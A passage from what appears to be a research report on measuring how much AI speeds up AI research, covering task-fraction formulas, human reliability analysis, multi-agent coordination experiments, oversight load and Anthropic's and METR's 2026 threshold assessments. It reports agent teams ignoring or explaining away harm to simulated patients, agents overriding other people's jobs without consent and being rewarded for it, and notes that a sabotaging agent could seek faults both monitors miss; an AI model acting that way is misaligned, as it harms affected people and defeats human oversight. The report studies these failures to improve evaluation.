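If AI speeds up tasks that take 26 percent of a job's time by a factor of ten, the job takes $0.74 + 0.026 = 0.766$ of its former time, a speed-up of 1.31. Making those tasks instantaneous would raise the speed-up only to 1.35. If the tasks take 90 percent of the time, making them ten times faster gives a speed-up of 5.3, and making them instantaneous gives 10.

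Anthropic's figure of 26 percent for the research that Claude leads can't be put directly into this formula, because it is a share of rated work rather than of time. A node's weight in the index may not match the hours that people spent on it before AI. The grade "leads" also doesn't specify a speed. Claude might finish one node fifty times faster than a person and another no faster at all, especially if someone spends an afternoon checking the result.

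The headline figure also leaves out gains on the rest of the work. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the index weights did equal time, that Claude made the 26 percent it leads ten times faster, and that it made the 64 percent on which it collaborates one and a half times faster. The job would then take

$$0.026 + 0.427 + 0.10 = 0.553$$

of its former time, a speed-up of 1.8. Almost half of the time saved would come from work outside the headline figure.

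The fraction $f$ also has to be measured on work done before AI, because today's timesheets no longer include the hours that AI has saved. Timesheets also omit waiting. If a training run takes a week no matter how quickly people write the code, that week belongs in the slow part of the formula, even though nobody was working on the run during that time.

### When the weakest task sets the limit

Amdahl's law assumes that a project needs its tasks in fixed proportions, so that doing more of one can't make up for doing less of another. Economists call such inputs perfect complements, and the usual example is left and right shoes. If a laboratory can write the code for 100 experiments a week but can analyze the results of only 20, it completes

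$$\min(100, 20) = 20$$

experiments. Averaging the two capacities would give 60, and doubling the coding capacity would raise the average to 110 without producing a single extra finding.

The economist Michael Kremer proposed a related rule in 1993, in which the quality of each task multiplies the value of all the others. Kremer named it after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In a simplified form, output is

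$$Y = B \times q_1 \times q_2 \times \cdots \times q_n$$

where $B$ is the output if every task goes perfectly and each $q$ is the quality of one task, from 0 to 1. The arithmetic is the same as for the twenty-step chain, but $q$ can also stand for work that someone finishes badly instead of failing outright.

If AI does nine of a project's ten tasks at a quality of 0.99 and the tenth, choosing what to study, at 0.5, the average quality is 0.94. But if output depends on the product of the task qualities, the project produces only 46 percent of what it could. If a new model then raises the tenth task to 0.9, the average rises four points, to 0.98, while output rises from 46 to 82 percent. An index that averages its tasks could therefore climb for years with little effect on the pace of research, then hardly move in the month when research speeds up sharply.

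The rule also makes fixing the last weak task more valuable when the other tasks are done well. If the other nine tasks had a quality of 0.9 instead of 0.99, the same improvement in the tenth would add 16 points of output instead of 37. The economists Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb apply this reasoning to AI in *O-Ring Automation*. In their model, workers who hand some tasks to machines use the time they save to do their remaining tasks better, so adding up the risk to jobs task by task overstates how many people the machines will displace.

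### Estimating uplift from lines of code

In July 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR tried to answer the empirical question of how strongly research tasks limit one another. Kwa started from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Assuming that AI helped only with code, Kwa wanted to know how much more research each person was producing.

Kwa assumed that researchers had spent half their time coding before AI. The other ingredient is the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, which measures how easily more code can make up for less of everything else a researcher does. It is 0 for left and right shoes and high for butter and margarine. If AI makes coding $g$ times faster per hour and researchers divide their time in the best way, their uplift is

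$$U = \left[\beta g^{\sigma - 1} + (1 - \beta)\right]^{1/(\sigma - 1)}$$

where $\beta$ is the share of time they spent coding before AI. With $\sigma = 0$ this is Amdahl's law. At $\sigma = 1$ the formula breaks down, and its limit is $U = g^\beta$.

Starting from the speed of coding, the answer would depend heavily on $\sigma$. If coding were eight times faster per hour, the formula would give an uplift of 2.2 at $\sigma = 0.5$ and 4.5 at $\sigma = 2$. But Kwa started from the amount of code, which also reflects how researchers chose to use their time. Each value of $\sigma$ then implies a different speed:

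| $\sigma$ | Coding speed-up per hour | Time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers spend less of their time coding, so AI must have made coding extremely fast for code output to still rise eightfold. If code is a good substitute, they spend most of the day coding, and a smaller speed-up is enough. The two effects nearly cancel at an eightfold increase, which Kwa calls a mathematical coincidence. The estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 if code is split into routine and high-stakes kinds and AI helps less with the high-stakes kind. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5.

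The argument also seems to rule out perfect complements. If researchers needed code and everything else in fixed proportions, even infinitely fast coding would only free the half of their time they used to spend on it. They could then double their other work, and could use only twice as much code. They produced eight times as much, so Kwa infers that the bottleneck is not that strict.

A skeptic can instead assume that the bottleneck is strict and conclude that most of the additional code is worthless. Kwa admits that this may be partly true. AI may use more lines to do the same thing, and in an earlier METR experiment developers added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Adjusting for a middle value of 1.83 reduces the increase in real code output to a factor of 4.4 and the uplift to about 2. Researchers may also write code because it has become fun. Kwa's formula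 assumes that they divide their time rationally, but developers in the same experiment thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them about 20 percent slower.

Nate Rush, a colleague at METR, gave these problems more weight. Rush suggested that AI code might be 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of it might have very little value, which would leave roughly 2.5 times as much real code. Kwa's simplest formula converts that to an uplift of 1.6. Rush found a doubling plausible but objected to concluding so much from a single metric.

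Anthropic could settle part of this by recording how its researchers spend their days. The two kinds of work are strong complements if researchers now spend a sixth of their time on code, and good substitutes if they spend five sixths. Anthropic could also have reviewers delete every unnecessary line from a sample of old and new code and compare what remains.

Research also depends on computing power, so even a firm figure for researcher uplift would not show how much faster research becomes. Kwa borrows a rule from Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, in which research speeds up by the researcher uplift raised to the power 0.55. An uplift of 2.83 then makes research 1.77 times faster if computing power stays the same. METR's later estimate of Anthropic's acceleration is too uncertain to show who was right about the code.

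### When AI changes which work people do

All of these formulas compare the same work before and after AI, but people choose to make different things when AI makes code easier to write. At METR, for example, Kwa saw colleagues use AI to do two things they would not have done by hand: build an interactive map of a project's tasks, and redo a project's whole statistical method for one sanity check.

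Suppose a team used to do 100 hours of work a week. It still does, and AI now does extra work each week that would have taken people another 300 hours. If each extra hour is worth 5 percent of an ordinary hour, AI does 75 percent of the work, measured in human hours, but the value of the work has risen by only 15 percent. AI's share of the work, though correct, is therefore almost useless for judging progress.

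The reader on Redwood Research's blog who objected to measuring "fraction of work done by AIs" for this reason preferred to ask how much faster people would have to work, without AI, to achieve the same progress. The reader still considered this measure imperfect, because faster people without AI would write less code and do more of other things. Kwa's uplift is a measure of this kind, so an uplift of 2.5 describes the total value produced and doesn't mean that everyone at a company does their old job two and a half times as fast.

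### Whether two checks fail together

Failures in the chain of steps were also assumed to be independent, an assumption that matters most when a developer relies on several safeguards. Suppose a reviewer and an automatic monitor each miss 1 faulty repair in 100. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss the same fault once in 10,000 cases. But if both trust the same misleading log entry, they may both miss the fault nearly every time that entry appears.

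Engineers in the nuclear industry have dealt with this problem for decades in human reliability analysis (HRA), which estimates how likely people are to fail at actions that safety depends on. One of the most widely used methods is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), from a 1983 handbook by Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann. Analysts break an operator's action into steps and draw a tree that branches at each step into success and failure. They assign an error probability to each step, adjust it for dependence on the step before, and calculate the chance that the whole action fails.

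THERP has five levels of dependence. Analysts choose one by considering, for example, how close together two steps are in time, in place and in function. If $N$ is the chance of failing at a step on its own, each level gives the chance of failing after a failure at the previous step. The last column applies them to two checks that each miss 1 case in 100:

| Dependence | Chance that the next step fails too | Both checks miss |
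|---|---|---|
| Zero | $N$ | 1 in 10,000 |
| Low | $(1 + 19N)/20$ | 1 in 1,700 |
| Moderate | $(1 + 6N)/7$ | 1 in 660 |
| High | $(1 + N)/2$ | 1 in 200 |
| Complete | $1$ | 1 in 100 |

Under high dependence, adding the second check only halves the number of missed faults. Improving the second check hardly helps, because even if it missed only 1 case in 1,000 on its own, the pair would still miss about 1 in 200. A developer would do better to replace it with a check that uses different evidence.

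Retrying also helps less when attempts are dependent. If an agent has a 50 percent chance of solving each problem and its attempts are independent, at least one of three attempts succeeds 88 percent of the time. If it always solves half the problems and never solves the others, three attempts do no better than one. METR's data lie between these cases. Zhao cites an analysis by Fithian and a colleague in which all of a model's runs on a task ended the same way 83 percent of the time, whereas independent runs would have done so about 60 percent of the time.

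THERP's levels look more precise than they are. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) points out that the weights behind them (1/20, 1/7 and 1/2) never had a documented basis. The handbook recommended revising them when data became available, but analysts have used them unchanged for more than forty years.

Yang and Park propose estimating dependence directly. If people fail the first action $w$ times and also fail the second in $m$ of those cases, the degree of dependence is

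$$a = \frac{m/w - N}{1 - N}$$

where 0 means none and 1 means complete. They tried this with students who were starting up a simulated reactor. Eight pairs of actions gave values from 0.2 to 1, but each pair had at most 16 trials, and one of the values of 1 came from a single student's double failure. The results are too thin to replace THERP's weights.

The formula could work much better for AI, because evaluators can easily repeat tests. Suppose they plant 1,000 faults, and each of two monitoring models misses 100. If the models' errors were independent, about 10 faults would get past both. If 46 do, the dependence is $(0.46 - 0.10)/0.90 = 0.4$, and the pair misses almost five times as many faults as it would with independent errors. This test covers accidental errors better than sabotage, since an agent trying to hide a fault can look for one that both monitors miss.

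### How HRA predictions compared with real crews

*The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014), by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and its partners, compared the predictions of such methods with the performance of real operators. Fourteen licensed crews handled simulated emergencies at a research centre in Halden, Norway. Each emergency had a simple version and a complicated one. Thirteen teams of analysts predicted the crews' failures without seeing the results, using THERP, methods derived from it and several alternatives.

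Crews performed very differently in the complicated versions. In one scenario, a tube ruptured in a steam generator, which transfers heat from the reactor's water to the water that drives the turbines. All fourteen crews found and isolated the damaged generator when their instruments worked. When the radiation indicators had failed, seven crews did not do so in time. Both versions required the same action, so a list of tasks would have had the same entry for each.

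Different methods gave very different probabilities for the same event. *Model, Method, and Data Issues in Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* reports a spread of close to three orders of magnitude between predictions and experiment. No method was consistently too cautious or too optimistic, but some analyses badly underestimated the probability of failure on the hardest actions. Often the analysts had overlooked the thinking crews still had to do while following a procedure. In other cases they noticed the difficulty but didn't include it in their estimate.

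The NRC also found that several methods had analysts split actions into subtasks but included no guidance on how far to go. This can make the estimated risk absurdly small. For example, an analyst might describe one review of a file as four separate glances, each with a 1 in 10 chance of missing a fault. Treating the glances as independent gives a 1 in 10,000 chance of missing the fault, even though the reviewer read the file only once.

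Predictions about dependence erred in the other direction. In a scenario where the steam generators lost their water supply, some crews failed to start an emergency cooling procedure before the generators boiled dry. Most analysts used THERP's approach and expected these crews to have trouble afterwards too, but all of these crews started the procedure in time to prevent damage to the reactor core. The situation had changed, and the new information helped them recover. The NRC has since developed a model based on how a first failure changes the circumstances of the next action. Earlier models were based mainly on what the two actions had in common.

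The later *U.S. HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Liao and colleagues, 2016) had several teams apply each method, so it could separate the effect of the method from the effect of the analyst. Its findings on the methods' strengths and weaknesses largely matched those of the international study.

There is still a good case for HRA. The NRC concluded that HRA can predict how crews will respond but needs important improvements. Analysts who worked out specific ways a crew might fail often described what later happened in the simulator, even when their probability estimates were poor. Plant managers can use such descriptions to fix a misleading display or a confusing procedure without knowing whether the risk is 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000. THERP also requires analysts to state how much one failure raises the chance of the next, an assumption that goes unstated when someone simply averages the tasks.

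## Coordination among AI agents and with their human supervisors

If an agent deploys a pipeline repair while a training run is reading the data, the repair may disrupt the run even if each is faultless on its own. A task list with separate grades for the repair and the run has no place to record this mistake. Developers also run more agents together than they used to. Wheatley explains that people give work to agents, which then assign dozens of separate tasks to subagents.

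### Dependencies and process losses

*The Interdisciplinary Study of Coordination* (1994), by the organization researchers Thomas Malone and Kevin Crowston, defines coordination as managing dependencies, so activities with no dependency between them need no coordination. It sorts dependencies by type because each type has its own remedies. Two agents that need the same GPUs share a resource, and a budget, a queue or a manager can settle who gets it. The cleaning program and the training run are producer and consumer, so the data must arrive on time and in a format the run can use. The repair and the run also have a timing constraint.

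A grade describes one task, so it doesn't capture dependencies, which involve at least two. A list of $n$ tasks contains $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, or 190 for twenty tasks and 71,253 for the 378 most specific kinds of work in Anthropic's index. The tasks in most of these pairs are unrelated, but someone has to know which pairs contain related tasks.

The psychologist Ivan Steiner put the consequence for human groups into a formula in 1972:

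$$\text{actual productivity} = \text{potential productivity} - \text{process losses}$$

Potential productivity is what the group could achieve if it made the best use of its members' abilities. Process losses come from poor coordination or weaker motivation. In Max Ringelmann's classic rope-pulling experiment, groups of eight pulled with only about half the combined force of eight people pulling alone. Alan Ingham and colleagues later found that people pulling alone pulled less hard when they believed others were pulling behind them, so poor coordination could not explain the whole loss. Steiner's formula has no term for groups that do better than their members' abilities suggest, but later researchers added one.

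Industrial-organizational psychologists have a method, team task analysis, for finding the tasks where such losses are likely. As Winfred Arthur and colleagues described it in 2005, raters answer two extra questions about each task: to what extent one person could do it well alone, and how the work passes between people. Answers to the second range from members working separately and pooling their results to everyone working on the problem at once. The 0-to-5 scale that Epoch AI and Anthropic use covers neither question. Evaluators could add both with little effort, and the answers would identify the tasks for which testing one agent is least informative. They would still need an experiment to find out how well a team of agents does those tasks.

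### When nobody owns the whole system

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine agents running on the same model. The team worked by task decomposition. One agent acted as project manager, split the job into eight modules and gave each to a coder. The coders shared a workspace but could not message one another.

In the first job, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost 4,000 dollars, discharging one cost 500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents had two goals, to catch at least 95 percent of cases and to keep the average cost per patient to 1,000 dollars. They could not meet both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the safety goal meant treating at least 27, at an average cost of at least

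$$\frac{27 \times 4000 + 73 \times 500}{100} = 1445 \text{ dollars}$$

Staying within the budget meant treating at most 14 patients and missing at least half of the cases. The agents knew both goals and had to choose a compromise.

Single agents leaned further towards safety than teams did. On Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models in the study, the team's share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's, so the team missed sixteen to seventeen more of the 28 patients. The gap was 36 points on Claude Opus 4.7, 35 on Opus 4.6, about 5 on Opus 4.1 and about 1 on Sonnet 4.6.

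The second job's results contradict the pattern in those numbers, where stronger models made worse teams. The agents built a program to recommend news articles, with one goal of attracting views and another of keeping out misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap this time, 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. An evaluator who had measured a model's team on one job could not have predicted how that team would behave on the other.

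Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, an idea from social psychology. In a 1968 experiment, John Darley and Bibb Latané let students overhear what sounded like another student having a seizure. Among those who thought nobody else could hear it, 85 percent reported the seizure before it ended, compared with 31 percent of those who thought four others were listening.

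Each coder had a module to finish, and no module covered the safety of the whole program. Teams ran the finished program on real data less often than single agents did, so they discovered less often that it was harming patients. When they did discover harm, they were less likely to try to fix it. Some agents ignored it, explained it away or left it to another agent. Averaged over the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. After adjusting for whether any agent had tested the program, found harm and attempted a repair, the gap was only 4 points.

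This evidence is strong but circumstantial, because nobody randomly assigned some runs to test the program. The model that labelled the transcripts also knew each run's final result, so hindsight may have biased its labels, though it had to quote evidence for each one. On the news job, the same three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7. The agents' behaviour was also understandable, because developers usually want an agent to stay within its assignment. An agent that rewrites other agents' files on its own initiative can do harm too.

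The researchers tried a group chat, had agents review one another's modules, told reviewers to look for safety problems, and told every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system. None of these measures reliably helped. The best remedy was to make one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any file, and have the manager write down the whole system's safety requirements before splitting up the work. On the sepsis job, the lead alone raised the team's score by 26 points, the requirements document alone by 15, and the two together by 32. The document seems to have made agents more cautious within their own modules, but it did not make them test more. All of these agents were Claude models, so teams built on other developers' models may need different remedies.

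### Agents that work for different people

Those teams at least had common goals. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents that each act for a different person and draw on something those people share. They wrote 77 scenarios in four settings, using requests that a current model could handle alone so that any shortfall would come from coordination. They then compared separate agents with a single coordinator serving everyone. Claude Opus 5 had these results in three of the settings:

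| Setting | What the agents share | Score | One coordinator | Separate agents that can message each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research computing | An overnight budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Software release | Machines that test code changes | Value of merged changes, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic | A full calendar | Urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% |

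In the fourth setting, personal assistants arranged group meals and trips, and the coordinator honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the separate agents did.

In one computing scenario, four researchers wanted work that needed 288 million tokens, with a budget of only 100 million. The sensible response is to rank the jobs and drop the least valuable, but no agent had the task of ranking everyone's jobs. Many agents did nothing. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 82 percent in teams of four to 25 percent in teams of sixteen. This drop resembles the rope-pulling result, although the larger teams also faced different scenarios.

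In tests by Paliskara and colleagues, GPT models and Alibaba's Qwen stopped or shrank other people's jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. An evaluator who measured only how much valuable work the group finished would therefore reward agents for overriding people. The researchers used a Claude model to judge consent and did not check its labels against human judgments, so the exact counts are uncertain.

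Missing information was rarely the problem for Opus 5 teams at the clinic. In 80 percent of the cases where they failed an urgent patient whose details had arrived over several calls, at least one agent had all the relevant facts by the end of the run. The teams scored higher when their agents could not message one another, at 81 percent against 70 on comparable runs, perhaps because they still had shared patient notes.

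Different remedies worked in different settings. Adding a lead agent with no jobs of its own helped in the computing scenarios, but putting a lead in charge of checkout made almost no difference in the meal and trip scenarios. There, the agent placing the order had nearly always been sent the crucial message, but had it in view only 47 to 67 percent of the time. When the researchers reran Opus 5's failed runs with a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read all its messages, 73 percent succeeded, compared with 46 percent of reruns without the rule. At the clinic, three instructions alone raised Opus 5's teams from 71 to 95 percent, well above the coordinator: book urgent patients for the same day, act on information from relatives, and make the booking before ending the call.

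### When splitting the work helps

A developer can also avoid coordination problems by not splitting the work. *When to Use Subagents* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) represents each job as a network of steps, with an arrow wherever a later step needs an earlier one, and looks for bridges, which are single links whose removal would cut the network in two. A bridge is a good place to bring in a subagent because little has to pass between the two parts. A market survey has many bridges, since each country profile connects to the final report and to little else. In a large program, a change to one file can affect a dozen others, so almost any way of dividing the work severs several links.

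Yuan and colleagues compared a single agent with three existing methods of splitting work and with their own method, which creates a subagent only where it predicts a bridge. These are the scores out of 100 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model:

| Kind of work | Single agent | Three existing methods | Splitting at predicted bridges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command-line tasks | 76.7 | 67.5 to 71.5 | 75.5 |
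| Building a code repository | 48.7 | 41.0 to 47.4 | 49.2 |
| Research reports | 51.5 | 48.4 to 54.4 | 55.2 |
| Everyday tasks | 53.6 | 52.7 to 65.9 | 71.8 |

The existing methods did worse than a single agent on both kinds of software work, but mostly did better on the other kinds of work. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna showed much the same pattern.

On the everyday tasks, the bridge method's score rose from 62 with at most two agents to 72 with four, then fell to 64 with six. Letting subagents create their own subagents lowered the score of 72 to 66, and a further layer lowered it to 63. These tasks averaged 2.8 bridges, and cutting each bridge adds one part, so they divide naturally into about four parts. This matches the number of agents that scored best, but Yuan and colleagues worked out the explanation after seeing the results, and testing two models on four benchmarks is not enough to establish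 a general rule.

In the last row of the table, the same model scored from 53 to 72 on the same tasks, depending on how its developers had organized it. A measurement of autonomy that gives a single figure for "the model" therefore leaves out part of what produced the score.

### The same scores, different groups

An experiment in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reduces the problem to arithmetic. Nine agents each had to send a job to one of two services without seeing the others' choices. Service A could complete six jobs and service B two, but the agents did not know this. An old report described A as having no capacity, and the agents then learned that A had just completed a job. Choosing A is a sensible use of that news, and an evaluator testing any one agent would pass it. But when all nine chose A, the group completed six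 jobs and B stood idle. If each agent had instead picked A at random with probability 0.81, the expected number of completed jobs would have been

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min(X, 6) + \min(9 - X, 2)\right] \approx 7.29$$

where $X$ is the number of agents that pick A. A coordinator who knew the capacities could have completed eight.

All nine agents would get full marks for using the evidence whether the group completed six jobs or eight. The sepsis experiment shows the same thing on a larger scale. The single agent and the team ran on the same model, so any score the model got on separate tasks applied to both, yet their results differed by as much as 59 points.

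An index of real work, such as Anthropic's, is less exposed to this problem than a set of laboratory tasks. If agents at the company interfere with each other and people have to step in, some of that should show up as lower grades. But this requires that the records include the conflict and that the judge link it to the right node, and a conflict between two nodes may not lower the grade of either.

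Multiplying one agent's output by a thousand will probably overstate what a thousand agents can do together, but treating poor teamwork as a safety margin may understate it, because poor teamwork can be so easy to fix. Opus 5's clinic teams gained 25 points from three instructions, without any new training. Poor coordination also makes a group of agents worse at carrying out a long plan but more likely to cause harm that none of them intended. METR investigated how agents behaved and collaborated in one real case of harmful joint behaviour, the 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face.

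An evaluator can study this by running the same work three ways: with one agent, with a team organized as the developer intends to use it, and with that team plus the best remedies known for coordination problems. The difference between the first two shows how much working as a team helps or hurts. The third is a better guide to what the group could do after someone had fixed its coordination. Such tests take a lot of compute. Running 74 of Paliskara and colleagues' scenarios once each with teams of Opus 5 agents takes about 3.4 billion tokens, and they ran most scenarios twenty times.

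### The person who supervises and approves

At the "leads" level, the group also includes a human who supervises the work and approves the result. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this role is harder than it sounds. Designers automate a process partly because they consider people unreliable, but then leave people to watch the machine and do the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate.

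Bainbridge argued that operators of an automated plant lose their skill at running it because they seldom do so, yet they have to take over when something unusual happens, which demands more skill than normal operation. Monitoring is also difficult, because people can concentrate for only about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. If designers gave the computer a decision because it can weigh more information faster than a person, the operator cannot check that decision in real time and can judge only whether it looks acceptable. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

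Suppose Claude leads the recovery of failed training runs. The engineers who approve its fixes in 2026 spent years making such fixes by hand and know what a subtly bad one looks like. An engineer who joins in 2028 may only ever have approved them. By then Claude will probably make fewer mistakes, and the remaining ones will be harder to spot. The node would be at "leads" in both years, even though the newer engineer is much less able to catch an error. Similarly, in the experiments pooled by Onnasch and colleagues, people coped worse with failures when automation had been choosing the actions.

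Frequent approval requests add to the difficulty. Neely (2026), in *Human oversight wears out the overseer (Marek Kowalkiewicz)*, relays Kowalkiewicz's account of "approval fatigue", in which a person who has answered twenty requests simply approves the next. The number is illustrative, not measured. Neely recommends asking for fewer approvals but still sees value in them, because people learn what a system does by reading every output early in a deployment.

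Engineers have advantages over plant operators. Operators may have only a few minutes to act when a reactor is failing, while a proposed change to a program can usually wait a few hours. The engineer can run tests, ask a colleague or another model to review the change, and often undo it later. Companies can also maintain their staff's skills by having them do some of the work by hand, much as pilots practise in simulators. But all of this takes time, and there is now far more work to supervise.

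### How much of the work people see

IT之家 reported that Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August 2026, an average of more than 370 per second. Looking at each decision for one second would have taken more than 1,700 people a full working month.

Human reviewers saw about one in 2,000 of the transcripts flagged for further checks, or roughly fifty of 100,000 each week. If each takes half an hour to review, those fifty take 25 hours, less than one person's working week. Reading all 100,000 would take 1,250 full-time reviewers.

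These quantities are weak evidence about the quality of oversight. Most of the billion decisions were presumably routine, such as opening a file, the fifty transcripts were those with the highest priority, and engineers also look at work they have requested themselves. Even so, people cannot supervise agents at this scale by watching everything they do. Delegation further reduces the share of the work that a person sees. If an agent gives parts of a job to 24 subagents, an engineer who reads everything that agent did before approving its result has still seen only one of 25 transcripts.

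Neely reports that the share of Anthropic's agent sessions devoted to supervision (managing other agents, writing standing instructions, building monitors and checking output) rose from 10 to 22 percent in six months. The figures come from one company's internal data and count sessions, not hours of work. But Malone and Crowston expected earlier information technology to have a similar effect, since organizations use more coordination as it becomes easier.

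Even with Anthropic's separate oversight figures, the index does not show how much attention people give to any particular kind of work that Claude leads. For each node at that level, an evaluator could record what fraction of results a person opened before approving them and how long they spent. Reading forty results a day at fifteen minutes each would take ten hours. If an engineer approves all forty and still has time for other work, either the results are very short or most of them go unread.

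## Deciding what a task score says about danger

After grading the tasks and adding up the scores, an evaluator still has to decide whether the total means the AI is dangerous. Anthropic made this decision several times in 2026, and outside evaluators checked much of its reasoning. As its task tests became less useful over the year, Anthropic relied first on its staff's opinions and later on the overall speed of its research.

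### Where Anthropic draws the line

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a voluntary framework in force since July, sets the threshold for automated AI R&D. Either of two conditions is enough to meet it:

- Full substitution: Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five.
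- Doubled progress: Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities as a whole to improve twice as fast as they would without much help from AI. The pace must also be double the fastest that Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models without such help. Finally, it must be plausible that much of the doubling comes from automating research, and not from extra staff or computing power.

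Doubled progress means two years of normal progress in one. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, the combined gain is ninefold, and a doubled year would bring an 81-fold gain ($9^2$). Doubling researchers' productivity is different, and Anthropic (2026) clarified the distinction in April because its earlier wording could have meant either.

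METR also refers to an early warning threshold. This appears to be a twofold speed-up, since that was the figure in dispute when METR and Anthropic assessed the mid-2026 models.

Task scores are useful evidence about whether models could fully replace staff, because staff do tasks. Early versions of Anthropic's policy used a benchmark of tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours. But task scores can't be combined into a rate of progress, so determining whether progress has doubled requires other evidence.

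### Sixteen opinions in February

By February 2026, Claude had saturated most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, meaning it passed nearly everything in them. A saturated test shows that a model has certain skills, but it no longer shows the upper limit of what the model can do, which a safety argument needs. Anthropic acknowledged that month that confidently ruling out that a model had reached the company's threshold was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

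Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Anthropic reasoned that a model unable to do this couldn't automate research and development, so the risk of a catastrophe by that route was very low.

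METR agreed that the risk was very low but found the evidence inadequate. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the lowest answer staff could give was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 had put the chance at 40 percent, they would all have ticked that box. METR recommended adding an option below 1 percent or letting people write in any percentage.

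Five of the 16 at first gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, but following up only the worrying answers could bias the result. One of the five never directly answered the question, and METR objected to Anthropic counting that as a no. Anthropic also told staff at the start of the survey that it would help to rule a safety level in or out, and asked in one table about capabilities "we don't expect to see".

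METR's most important objection would apply even to a perfect survey. AI could take over all the engineering, run every experiment and analyze the results while people still chose the overall direction. Research might then speed up enormously even though AI could not replace the whole staff. Anthropic had shown at best that full automation was distant, but its own threat model included dangers that could arrive earlier.

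METR accepted the conclusion because of evidence from outside the report. Its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 was not capable enough, and the public had used the model for months without any credible account of it automating a dangerous field. Waiting for such accounts is a poor way to check the next model, though, because they can only come after people start using it.

### Close to two in August

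Anthropic's next risk report, published on August 14, covered models up to July 15 and rated the risk from automated R&D as low. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic was less confident in this rating because its best task-based tests had saturated.

In the public version, Anthropic described AI as making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, in which Anthropic was less certain. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than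 "less than two".

In its November 5 review, METR accepted the low rating even though the July models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold. The low rating and the crossed threshold are compatible because a laboratory can work twice as fast with AI while people still direct the research and check the results. But the review appeared 113 days after the period it covered. If the pace of progress had doubled, Anthropic would have made as much progress in that time as it previously made in about seven and a half months.

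### What METR concluded in October

METR published its independent assessment of Anthropic's acceleration on the same day as the review. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people that interviewed about fifteen employees and studied data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work. The team saw scores for unreleased models but did not use them.

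The main public evidence was AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that AECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers uncertainty in each model's score, but not the choice of models or assumptions about how difficulty varies between tasks. Including unreleased models also affected the result. Mowshowitz reports an earlier estimate of about 1.7 and points out that someone looking only at public models could still see a single jump with Claude Mythos instead of lasting acceleration.

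The estimate fell to 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

The measured acceleration also depends on the comparison period. METR compared the past year with March 2024 to October 2025, which may have been unusually slow for Anthropic. If the company's fastest earlier pace was 25 percent higher than its pace in that period, an acceleration of 1.9 falls to $1.9/1.25 = 1.52$. The policy requires a doubling of the fastest sustained pace, so AECI alone cannot show that Anthropic has met that requirement.

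Most of the METR team nevertheless estimated a speed-up of about two for well-specified tasks, though a figure near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. They attributed most of the current acceleration to AI and were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. They thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, and one researcher told them that hiring was probably the biggest. AI still could not make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model, although staff described "signs of life".

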